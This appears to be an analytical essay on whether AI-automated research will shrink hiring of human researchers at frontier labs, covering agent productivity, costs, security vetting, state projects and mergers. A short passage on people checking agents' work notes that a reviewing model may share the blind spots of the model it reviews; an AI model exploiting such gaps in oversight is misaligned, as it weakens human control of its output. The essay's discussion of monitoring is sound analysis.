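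### People have to choose and check what agents produce

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the early 1980s as computers took over control of dangerous machinery. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work without reducing the amount, and creates some kinds of work that nobody did before. Hochstein sees this at Anthropic, where agents spend more time waiting for human input than working.

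At a lab, the new work includes deciding which of an agent's results to believe and making sure its code does what the researcher intended. Someone also has to take responsibility for the outcome. If people keep reading one line of code in ten, 45 times as much code means 45 times as much reading. The need for this oversight may become more pressing as AI gets better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing and monitoring AI systems will matter much more if they can build their own successors.

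AI can do a lot of this checking too. Paleka's list of research tasks that labs could automate soon includes looking for bugs and suspicious logic, monitoring experiments and flagging problems. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees are already building tools to monitor their agents. A lab in a hurry can also lower its standards and have people read one line in a thousand. And idle agents may not justify hiring more people. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

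Even with automated checking, people will still have work to do. A model that reviews code may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it, especially if they are the same model, so a person has to decide how far to trust the review. Responsibility is even harder to hand over, because a company that releases a dangerous system will have to answer for it regardless of who wrote the code. But one executive can sign off on any amount of work, so accountability should keep some people employed for a long time without requiring more of them as output grows. The number would grow only if labs wanted people to examine the work closely, and competition pushes labs to examine it less.

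### When hiring would stop growing

Most people who make this case are talking about the present or the next few years. Rao was describing hires that Anthropic had already made. Paleka expects labs to eventually train AI to choose good ideas by letting it propose ideas, run the experiments and learn from the results. He thinks Claude will ultimately take most of Anthropic's actions, and that it will no longer make sense to measure progress by how productive each human researcher is. Labs would then have no reason to hire people to direct agents. Their incentive to hire researchers to keep them from rivals should fade at about the same time. Mowshowitz said on the podcast Cognitive Revolution that he would know the end-game had begun when AI was driving progress so much that human research talent no longer mattered.

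Hiring could level off well before that. According to a podcast by the AI company SmarterX, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, AI might design its successors while people only oversee it, or AI might do much of the development while people still set the direction. Anthropic considers the third most likely, and even in that future, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, Anthropic's 5,300 employees could do the work of 530,000, and the company would need a use for all that output before it had any reason to hire more. Paul Roetzer of SmarterX takes the forecast as a reason to stay small, and thinks his company could bring in $100 million a year with 100 people or fewer.

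Nobody making the case has given a firm date for when research hiring will stop growing. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher with a system that is as good at choosing ideas as at testing them, growth could stop there within about two years of Rao's interview. If judgement proves hard to train, growth could last much longer. Forethought's report lists tasks that might still need people after AI has fully automated a company's research, such as maintaining physical infrastructure and meeting stakeholders, but neither is a researcher's job.

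## The case that automated research will cut hiring

Hiring could fall well before AI can do everything a researcher does. A lab that hires a researcher expects several years of work from her. If it thinks AI will do most of that work by her second or third year, she may not be worth hiring, even if she would be useful today. The case for lower hiring depends mainly on this expected drop in her usefulness.

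Few people have made the whole case in public. The bluntest version comes from a professor at a Chinese university, interviewed anonymously for a study, who said that once AI can run complete research cycles, people will be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They found seven through published papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four used to. People who already took automated research seriously probably had more reason to accept, so the sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

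Seventeen of the 25 participants described much the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole cycle by itself. Those at frontier labs mostly thought the route was clear, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Six participants worried about people losing their jobs or their relevance. But the interviewers did not ask about hiring, so the professor's remark that "the companies don't need so many researchers" is one person's opinion.

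The predictions about AI itself have held up well. One participant at a frontier lab assumed that the length of task AI can complete would double every four months, a rate that would reach 40 hours in about spring 2027. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, put the length at about 12 hours in 2026, less than two doublings short of 40. A PhD student expected AI to find much better ways of doing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, within a year or two. By November 2026 some of OpenAI's pre-training researchers were developing solutions jointly with its coding agent, and one credited the agent with important ideas, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Nobody can yet check the professor's prediction, because no lab has said that its AI runs the whole cycle.

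### Labs staffed mostly by AI

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, predicted early in 2026 that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of the new workers would be AI agents. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he imagines a lab with 1,000 researchers and engineers, where 800 look for small improvements to existing methods and 200 investigate new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which AI can increasingly do for them.

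Ball's example helps explain why labs might hire fewer people, though he doesn't predict that they will. He is unsure how many improvements the 800 have left to find. If many remain, a lab can use agents to search for them and add more agents whenever it wants to search faster. If few remain, agents will soon find them, leaving little for anyone to do. In either case, the lab has little reason to hire more people, unless agents still need people to direct them.

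Ball's prediction came true within the year, if measured by running time. Wilmers and colleagues found that in August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. For a company of about 5,000 people, that is equivalent to the working hours of about 30,000 more. But Anthropic's human staff nearly tripled over the same year, so a lab can become mostly AI by this measure without slowing its hiring.

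*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes what happens to a lab's staff. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American lab with about 3,000 employees in early 2026. By January 2027, its AI is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but it is only as good as a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff at "research taste", the ability to choose what to study. Each researcher now manages a team of AIs.

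AI 2027 describes a fictional lab, OpenBrain, that gets a superhuman coder in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it. OpenBrain keeps its engineers because they have the skills needed to manage the copies. By June most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging their AIs. The best researchers still add something, but when they propose an idea, the AI often replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. By September a single copy is better at AI research than any human.

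If events went like this, strong hiring would tell an applicant almost nothing about the following year. Only three months separate the point at which OpenBrain still needs its engineers from the point at which most of its people are superfluous. A researcher who joined in January would have five months of useful work. (The scenario also has OpenBrain remove some staff for security reasons, which costs it little because so much of the work is automated.)

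The scenario's staffing details for 2026 were close. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that March, and Krishna Rao was already describing Anthropic's staff as managers in the spring, months earlier than in the scenario. The AI's abilities may be behind the scenario's schedule. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents could complete without help 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. That is far from matching the best human experts by January. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is March 2028, six months after the scenario's superhuman one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call much of their work guesswork, and the part about redundant researchers is set entirely in 2027.

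### Junior tasks go first

New researchers usually start with small, well-defined jobs such as cleaning data, launching experiments and watching for faults. Clark points out that many of these jobs take a person a few hours, which puts them within reach of current AI. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. iXBT reports that the agents also answered 72% of technical questions successfully.

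Labs used to hire juniors partly because experienced researchers needed large teams to run their experiments. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Claude now does that work at Anthropic. Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, although it hired more technical staff overall.

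Large technology companies have also cut entry-level hiring. In *AI 2027* the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026, and the real one was weak. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites SignalFire figures showing that entry-level hiring at 12 big companies was about 65% lower than in 2019. AI can't explain all of that drop, because the comparison starts years before coding agents existed. An Anthropic study of American survey data that starts in 2022 found a smaller fall, of about 14%, in the rate at which young people entered the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Upstox.

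Replacing junior hires with senior ones doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of hires, but it would if there weren't enough experienced people available. Suppose a lab wants 100 researchers and would once have hired 40 experienced people and 60 beginners. If it now hires only experienced people and can find just 55 suitable ones, its research hiring falls by 45%.

### A salary against the computing power it would buy

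A lab can spend money on another researcher or on more computing power for the researchers it has. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model in 2024, according to one estimate from that year. Newer comparable figures are hard to find. In the first half of 2026, personnel made up 26% of Anthropic's combined spending on personnel and computing, but that figure covers the whole company, including the computers that serve its customers.

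A former frontier lab employee interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that, once AI can do research, $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. He was explaining why a lab might keep its best AI for its own use. Clark similarly expects that, for companies in general, spending on AI will become steadily more valuable than spending on labour.

By October 2026, according to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, four times the August rate. Over 250 working days, that would come to about $600,000. This is more than the $405,000 to $485,000 a year that Anthropic was offering a senior engineer in one advertisement found by Zero G Talent, a recruitment site, but less than half of the $1.3 million that an average Anthropic employee cost with stock included.

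OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so agents make each person about two thirds more productive. The table compares the yearly cost of the two teams, using Anthropic's $1.3 million per person and OpenAI's use of agents.

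| Team with the same output | Agents, per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people without agents | none | $13.0 million |
| Six people with agents, at $2,400 a day | $0.6 million | $11.4 million |
| Six people with agents, at $4,000 a day | $1.0 million | $13.8 million |
| The same six if AI prices halved | $0.5 million | $10.8 million |

The second row understates the cost of agents because it uses the median researcher. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers used at least $23,000 of computing a day, which raises the average to well over $3,000. The smaller team stops being cheaper at about $3,500 a day, so at customer prices, replacing researchers with agents probably saved little or nothing in October. By these figures, $100,000 of computing was worth at most roughly $145,000 in salary, far below the $1 million in the interview.

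How well customer prices reflect a lab's own cost of running agents depends on how much computing power it has. A lab can run its agents for less than it charges customers. But if it is short of chips, agents are expensive even for the lab, because every hour of computing time they use is an hour it can't sell or use for an experiment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run.

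The price of tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) is falling, which would favour the smaller team. An index reported in IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens* fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. If prices halved again, the six people with agents would cost about a sixth less than the ten without. Even so, OpenAI's token bill has risen, because its researchers keep finding more for agents to do.

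The comparison also depends on the lab wanting a fixed amount of research. If it wants as much as it can get, it will keep all ten people and give them agents too. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have bought about 18% more computing by halving its personnel costs, though that gain will shrink as its computing budget grows. The trade-off matters most to a research manager with a fixed budget, who may well prefer more agents to another researcher.

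### Training people for work that may disappear

A new researcher has to learn a lab's code and methods before she is much use, and her colleagues have to teach her. Suppose this takes six months, and a quarter of one colleague's time during those months. If each of them costs the lab $1.3 million a year, the lab spends about $810,000 before it gets anything back. If her work is then worth $400,000 a year more than she costs, the lab needs another two years to recover its money.

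If OpenAI hired a researcher in January 2027 and then met its March 2028 target with a system that could replace her, she would do only eight months of useful work after her training, and the lab would lose more than $500,000 on her. A lab that expected this would not hire her, and if the target then slipped, it would have turned down a good researcher.

But agents also make training cheaper. OpenAI's researchers already take many technical problems to agents and ask colleagues less often. If agents cut the new researcher's training to two months and colleagues spent no time on it, it would cost the lab about $220,000, which the lab would recover in under seven months. Hiring her would then make sense even with the 2028 target. The argument from training costs is strongest for work that a newcomer can learn only from other people, such as deciding which large experiments to run.

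Fast progress can also make a researcher's knowledge obsolete. She may spend a year mastering a training method and then see her lab drop it. The problem is worse for OpenBrain's researchers, because their AI can draw on the results of far more experiments than they can. But obsolescence also hurts established staff, who have more old knowledge to lose than newcomers do. Good judgement about experiments probably lasts longer than knowledge of any one method. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic have started to value this judgement more relative to technical expertise.

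Human researchers may lose even their advantage in judging which ideas deserve attention. One of OpenAI's pre-training researchers said that he was still better at this than AI, but he was not at all confident that he would stay ahead for long.

### Hiring less now to avoid layoffs later

A company can shrink without dismissing anyone only as fast as its employees leave. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, loses 5% of them a year and expects to need 4,000 in two years. If it stops hiring today, it will still have about 4,500 and will have to dismiss about 500. If it first hires another 500, it will have to dismiss nearly 1,000. The fewer people leave, the earlier a lab has to stop hiring to avoid dismissals, and few people leave Anthropic.

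Sam Altman gave this reason when he said in January 2026 that OpenAI would slow its hiring. Startup Fortune reports that large technology companies have similarly mostly hired fewer juniors without dismissing the ones they had. Anthropic tracks which jobs are at risk from AI and moves the people in them to other roles, according to NDTV. Each person it moves fills a vacancy that might have gone to an outsider.

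The frontier labs haven't acted as though they were very worried about layoffs. Two months after Altman's announcement, OpenAI was reportedly planning to almost double its staff. A lab whose revenue is growing several-fold a year can usually find other work for people. A lab should want to avoid layoffs more if it comes to believe it has a date for automating research.

### How well the case survives the objections

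Researchers do much more than write code. Fifteen of the interview participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. OpenAI's experience so far supports the view that ideas are harder to automate. Its staff said the main ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people.

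The need for original ideas protects some researchers better than others. In Ball's imaginary lab, the 200 people who look for new methods would keep their jobs, but the 800 who refine existing ones need original ideas less often. If Ball has the proportions roughly right, AI could take over most research jobs without producing a brilliant idea. Ball thinks deciding which projects get computing power will be much harder to automate than coding, because it involves argument and office politics. That work needs a fairly small number of experienced people whom colleagues trust.

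Agents also still fail at long, open-ended projects. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they struggle to plan experiments and judge research, and that people often have to correct work that looks finished. Until that changes, a lab that replaced its researchers with agents would get a lot of unreliable research.

But AI agents are improving quickly. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 13% to 35%. By October they did better on these tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give them. A lab deciding whether to hire someone for three years has to consider how much agents will improve in that time, so a 35% success rate today is only weak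 evidence that it will still need that person.

History seems to give more reason for optimism. Compilers automated the translation of programs into machine code, and later tools automated much else, yet the number of programmers grew for decades. Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, had seen no significant effect from AI on the American labour market by July 2026, when the latest unemployment rate was 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued a month earlier that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to AI.

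We can't use national statistics to predict hiring at the labs, because the unemployment rate wouldn't visibly change even if every frontier lab stopped hiring researchers. The history of programming is more relevant, but compilers still left people to decide what a program should do and to write it. Labs are trying to build AI that can do the remaining work too, so past tools are a poor guide to what happens if the labs succeed.

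Clark thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. Labs that had cut research hiring would then have too few researchers to fix it.

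## The case that secrecy, mergers and state control will close labs to newcomers

A lab could want more human researchers and still hire very few newcomers, because a newcomer might be working for a foreign government, or might leave within a year and tell a rival what she has learned. The argument from automation was that AI will lower the value of a new researcher's work, but these risks don't depend on how well AI can do her job. They could keep labs closed to applicants even if Krishna Rao is right that AI makes people more worth hiring.

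Suppose one recruit in 2,000 would leak secrets that are worth $1 billion to the lab. Each new hire then carries an expected loss of $500,000. If a researcher's work is worth $400,000 a year more than she costs, the lab recovers that loss in 15 months. But if better models raise the value of those secrets to $4 billion, the expected loss rises to $2 million and takes five years to recover, even though her work is worth just as much. Existing employees could leak too, but the lab has watched them for years and they already know most of its secrets.

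Background checks that caught nine spies in ten would cut the expected loss from $2 million to $200,000, and hiring her would make sense again. So secrecy closes a lab to newcomers only if the lab has no cheap way to tell which recruits are safe or to limit what an unsafe one can learn.

### Secrecy inside the labs

Google, OpenAI and other Silicon Valley companies tightened their screening of staff and job applicants in 2024, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Vedomosti's *FT* (2024). They feared that foreign governments would use compromised employees to access their data and intellectual property.

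OpenAI tightened its security again the following year, with stricter control of sensitive information and "enhanced vetting of staff", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). It sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Futurism reports that OpenAI put fingerprint scanners around its offices and strengthened physical security at its data centres.

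OpenAI also adopted compartmentalisation, restricting each project's information to the few employees who need it. The company calls this "information tenting". For example, people working on o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

Tenting can shut a newcomer out after she has been hired. Someone who joins a lab to make its most advanced model safer might spend her first year outside the tent that contains it. The lab's figures would record a new researcher, but she would have no more influence over that model than an outsider. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine this at its most extreme. By January 2027 only the immediate team, the lab's leadership and security staff, and a few dozen officials know what OpenBrain's best model can do. (So do the Chinese spies who have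 been inside the company for years.)

But tenting can also help a lab stay open to newcomers. With good internal barriers, a lab can hire thousands of people and trust only a few hundred with its main secrets, instead of having to trust everyone with everything. OpenAI's growth fits this, since its staff grew almost sixfold between late 2023 and March 2026 even though it tightened its security twice in that time.

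In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device, a case that tested how well these measures work. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, identifies him as a Saudi national who joined in 2025. According to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), he started in July, the month the Financial Times reported the enhanced vetting. A specialist team found the device on 30 September while searching a conference room for surveillance equipment. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

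Prosecutors say the engineer had been in contact with a Saudi royal, and the FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). But prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

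If the allegations are true, a search of the room worked where screening had failed. A lab could respond by searching more rooms, which would have no effect on applicants, or by hiring fewer people whose backgrounds are hard to check. It's too early to tell which OpenAI will choose.

OpenAI introduced its August 2026 security rules for a different reason. It had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model, which meant Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access and extra encryption among the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company reduced "standing privileges", or permissions that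 stay on even when unused.

These rules mainly limit what AI systems, and the computers they run on, can reach. Neither announcement mentions background checks or recruitment. The rules could still have affected new researchers, because OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of the new standard, and much of it was still on hold on 18 August. But OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run ten days later (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), so any effect on hiring was probably brief.

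### A project run by the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that no private company could protect the technology from a determined foreign intelligence service. He expects the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. They would face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

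A team that small would have little room for newcomers. Suppose three labs with 1,000 researchers each merged and chose 300 people for the core. An outsider would then compete for any vacancy with the 2,700 researchers left out, whose work the project's managers could easily check.

But Aschenbrenner doesn't expect every AI job to become restricted. He compares the likely arrangement between the government and the labs to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are private companies, and he expects the labs to develop civilian uses of the technology once the initial danger has passed. A lab might then keep hiring thousands of people but let almost none of them work on its most important research.

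In *AI 2027* the state takes control more gradually. OpenBrain stays a private company, but by May 2027 its contract with the Defense Department requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time. The lab sidelines or dismisses some of the others, and losing them is "only somewhat costly" because AI already does so much of the research. So automation makes it easier for a lab to act on the security argument, although the argument doesn't depend on automation.

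Others had called for such a project before 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to set up a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (AI with general human-level ability). The paper also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

The government did something much milder. In September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the force won't function as an AI research laboratory, so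 it is unlike Aschenbrenner's project despite its name. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

The Super Intelligence Force has a strong interest in security. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer is among the force's leaders and that it will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks. In an interview after the force's first meeting, Clayton said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" that AI companies had to guard against, and cited the OpenAI case (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). The force's report, due around the start of February 2027, could recommend security clearances for lab staff.

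Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would be much more worried about AI by about 2026. He also expected fear of China to bring the government in, but so far that fear has been one reason Trump has resisted tighter regulation, since he thinks a slowdown would help Chinese companies. A major theft could still change his mind, but in autumn 2026 a state-run project by 2027 looked unlikely.

The effect on applicants would depend heavily on when the government stepped in. Aschenbrenner thinks this might happen a couple of years before AI begins improving itself rapidly, or only once that is under way. Early vetting could shut out people the labs still needed. If the government waited, AI would probably be doing most of the research already, and labs would have few openings left.

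### Fewer labs

Mergers could reduce openings without any government involvement. After two labs merge, they need one team to train their largest models instead of two. The merged lab also has one fewer rival, so it has less reason to hire researchers just to keep them from working elsewhere.

Applicants would also have fewer places to apply. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of an offer from each lab and the labs decide independently. With three labs, her chance of at least one offer is 49%. With two it's 36%, and with one it's 20%. The real drop would be smaller because labs look for similar qualities and often reject the same people.

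The cost of computing pushes the industry towards fewer labs. *Situational Awareness* predicts two or three leading labs, partly because the biggest chip clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and partly because labs no longer publish their most important methods. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario that opens in early 2027, also has three dominant American companies. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments show how hard it would be for a new company to catch up.

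*AI 2027* describes a faster route, in which the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to take over the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The other labs' researchers would have little computing power left for experiments, and OpenBrain would not need to hire them because AI does most of its research by then.

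Consolidation hadn't gone nearly that far by autumn 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were still competing at or near the frontier. xAI had become part of SpaceX, but SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own, so the number of labs stayed the same. Most other deals, such as OpenAI's agreements to buy Promptfoo and Astral, were small and brought in staff or products. When a lab hires a startup's whole team, as Anthropic did with Humanloop, it may fill jobs that it would otherwise have advertised.

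New labs also keep appearing. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Companies like this need researchers immediately and can't always get famous ones. It is less clear whether they give newcomers more chances to influence superhuman AI, because a small lab without enough computing power may have no say in how it is built. Such a lab may also struggle to keep staff. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. For a newcomer, the main benefit of working at a small lab may be experience that could later get her into a larger one.

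### Restrictions on staff and restrictions on hiring

Most measures that labs and governments had taken by autumn 2026 applied to existing lab staff or to computers. Chinese companies have gone furthest in restricting their staff. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

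| Measure | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Tighter screening at Google, OpenAI and others, 2024 | Staff and job applicants |
| DeepSeek's travel limits, 2025 | Staff |
| OpenAI's information tenting and enhanced vetting, 2025 | Staff |
| OpenAI's requirements for Astra, August 2026 | AI systems and computer networks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' policing of themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Federal policy |

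Only the 2024 screening explicitly covered applicants, and Vedomosti doesn't say how many people the companies turned away. None of the reports on these measures describes a hiring freeze or a fall in recruitment for security reasons. There is therefore almost no evidence that secrecy has reduced hiring, though labs would have little reason to announce a reduction, and a company can reject a few more applicants each month without outsiders noticing.

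Restrictions on staff can still reduce hiring by putting people off. Someone with several offers may refuse the one that would require her to give up her passport or her freedom to talk about her work. The lab would then hire fewer people even though it was trying to hire just as many. Aschenbrenner jokes that whatever secure site the government finds won't have the comforts of a San Francisco researcher's life, but he expects those invited to feel a duty to go.

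### The Manhattan Project and other replies

Secrecy has not always kept projects small. The Manhattan Project, America's secret atomic bomb programme, employed about 129,000 people in June 1944, according to Vincent Jones's official history for the US Army. The project started small. Situational Awareness recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money, and had to wait months for it.

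The total is a poor guide to research jobs, because about two thirds of those 129,000 people were construction workers and most of the rest were plant operators. A state AI project might have a similar workforce, with Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers greatly outnumbered by electricians building data centres.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, is a better comparison. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, first thought he would need about 50 scientists and 50 technicians. By the end of 1944 about 5,700 people lived there, including families. The work was much harder than he expected, and only people could do it. A secret AI project that began while people still did most of the research might grow in the same way, but one that began after AI had taken over the research could run more copies of its models instead of hiring.

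Security work creates jobs. OpenAI strengthened its cybersecurity team in 2025, and meeting the August 2026 standards took "substantial engineering work". But most of these jobs suit security engineers better than AI researchers. They also may not last, because OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon.

Disclosure laws also make it harder for labs to hide what they are building, though they don't require labs to hire anyone. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large AI developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its headcount when it filed to sell shares.

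Labs may not reveal that they have stopped hiring. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report on automation to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Researcher headcount isn't among the metrics they consider most promising for such reports. If one lab stopped hiring while another expanded, an industry total would hide the change.

### The people whom vetting would exclude first

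In AI 2027, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and others, three groups suffer when the lab OpenBrain introduces security clearances: some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with AI safety. The lab fears that the last group might become whistleblowers. A real lab in a hurry might act the same way, because it can check an applicant's nationality and public statements quickly, whereas a proper investigation takes months.

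The risk to foreign researchers depends on their nationality. Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan and South Korea in the American coalition, so their citizens might keep their access while Chinese citizens lost theirs. Excluding foreigners would change who gets hired more than how many people get hired, at least at first. A lab with 50 places and 100 suitable applicants, 40 of them foreign, could still fill every place with Americans. It would lose some of its best candidates, and Americans who would otherwise have missed out would get in. It would have to hire fewer people only if it had more than 60 places.

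Nationality is also a crude test for spies. In AI 2027, the last spy at OpenBrain survives the purge because he or she isn't Chinese. At Los Alamos, excluding foreigners would not have stopped Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. It would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who did some of the project's most important work and was still an Italian citizen when America went to war with Italy.

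People who have criticised labs in public may be easier to reject than foreigners, because there are fewer of them and a hiring manager can give some other reason. Laws that protect whistleblowers might make a wary lab more cautious about hiring, since it can't legally punish an employee for reporting a danger but can avoid hiring someone who seems likely to report one. There is little public evidence that labs already avoid hiring such people. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other research, so at least one lab wanted that work to continue under tighter security.

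Oppenheimer's history suggests that a lab may overlook a researcher's opinions only for as long as it needs her. Army security officers distrusted him because of his links to communists, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had him cleared in 1943 because Groves considered him essential. The government revoked his clearance in 1954, when it had many other weapons scientists. A lab may be less willing to overlook a newcomer's opinions, because she has had no chance to become essential.

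## When AI researchers raise or lower the demand for human ones

A lab willing to let newcomers in still has to decide how many researchers it needs. People who expect more hiring think cheaper research will make labs want enough extra projects to create more work for human researchers than AI takes over, and people who expect less hiring disagree.

### A simple model

The numbers in this model are invented to illustrate the logic and don't come from any lab. Suppose AI does a fraction f of research tasks at negligible cost and people do the rest. The cost of a project then falls to (1 − f) of what it was. How much more research the lab wants at the lower cost depends on its price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 2, a 1% fall in cost makes the lab want about 2% more research. Relative to a starting level of 1:

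research wanted = (1 − f)^(−e)

human labour = (1 − f) × (1 − f)^(−e) = (1 − f)^(1 − e)

If a lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI learns to do half of their tasks, each project needs half as many people. If e is 1.5, the lab wants 2.83 times as much research, so it needs 1,414 researchers. If e is 0.5, it wants 1.41 times as much and needs 707.

| Share of tasks AI does | Human labour if e = 1.5 | Human labour if e = 0.5 |
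|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If e is 1.5, the lab keeps hiring until AI does nearly all the research tasks. When AI does 99% of them, the lab has ten times its original research staff. Once AI does all of them, the lab needs no human researchers, however much research it wants. Applicants would see more openings every year, with no warning that hiring was about to stop.

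If e is 0.5, the lab could stop hiring while it still needs most of its researchers. Suppose the lab starts with 1,000 researchers, 10% of them leave each year, and AI takes three years to reach half of the tasks. If the lab hired nobody in that time, it would still have 729 researchers, slightly more than the 707 it needed.

Hiring so far does little to show which value of e is closer to the truth. With f at 0.26, the share of its research that Anthropic said Claude led in August 2026, the lab would need 16% more researchers if e were 1.5 and 14% fewer if e were 0.5. Anthropic's staff and revenue were growing too fast for an effect of either size to be visible.

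### What could make demand run out

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, gives an extreme example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators at the lower price, the firm needs only one worker. In the model, this case is f = 0.9 and e = 0.

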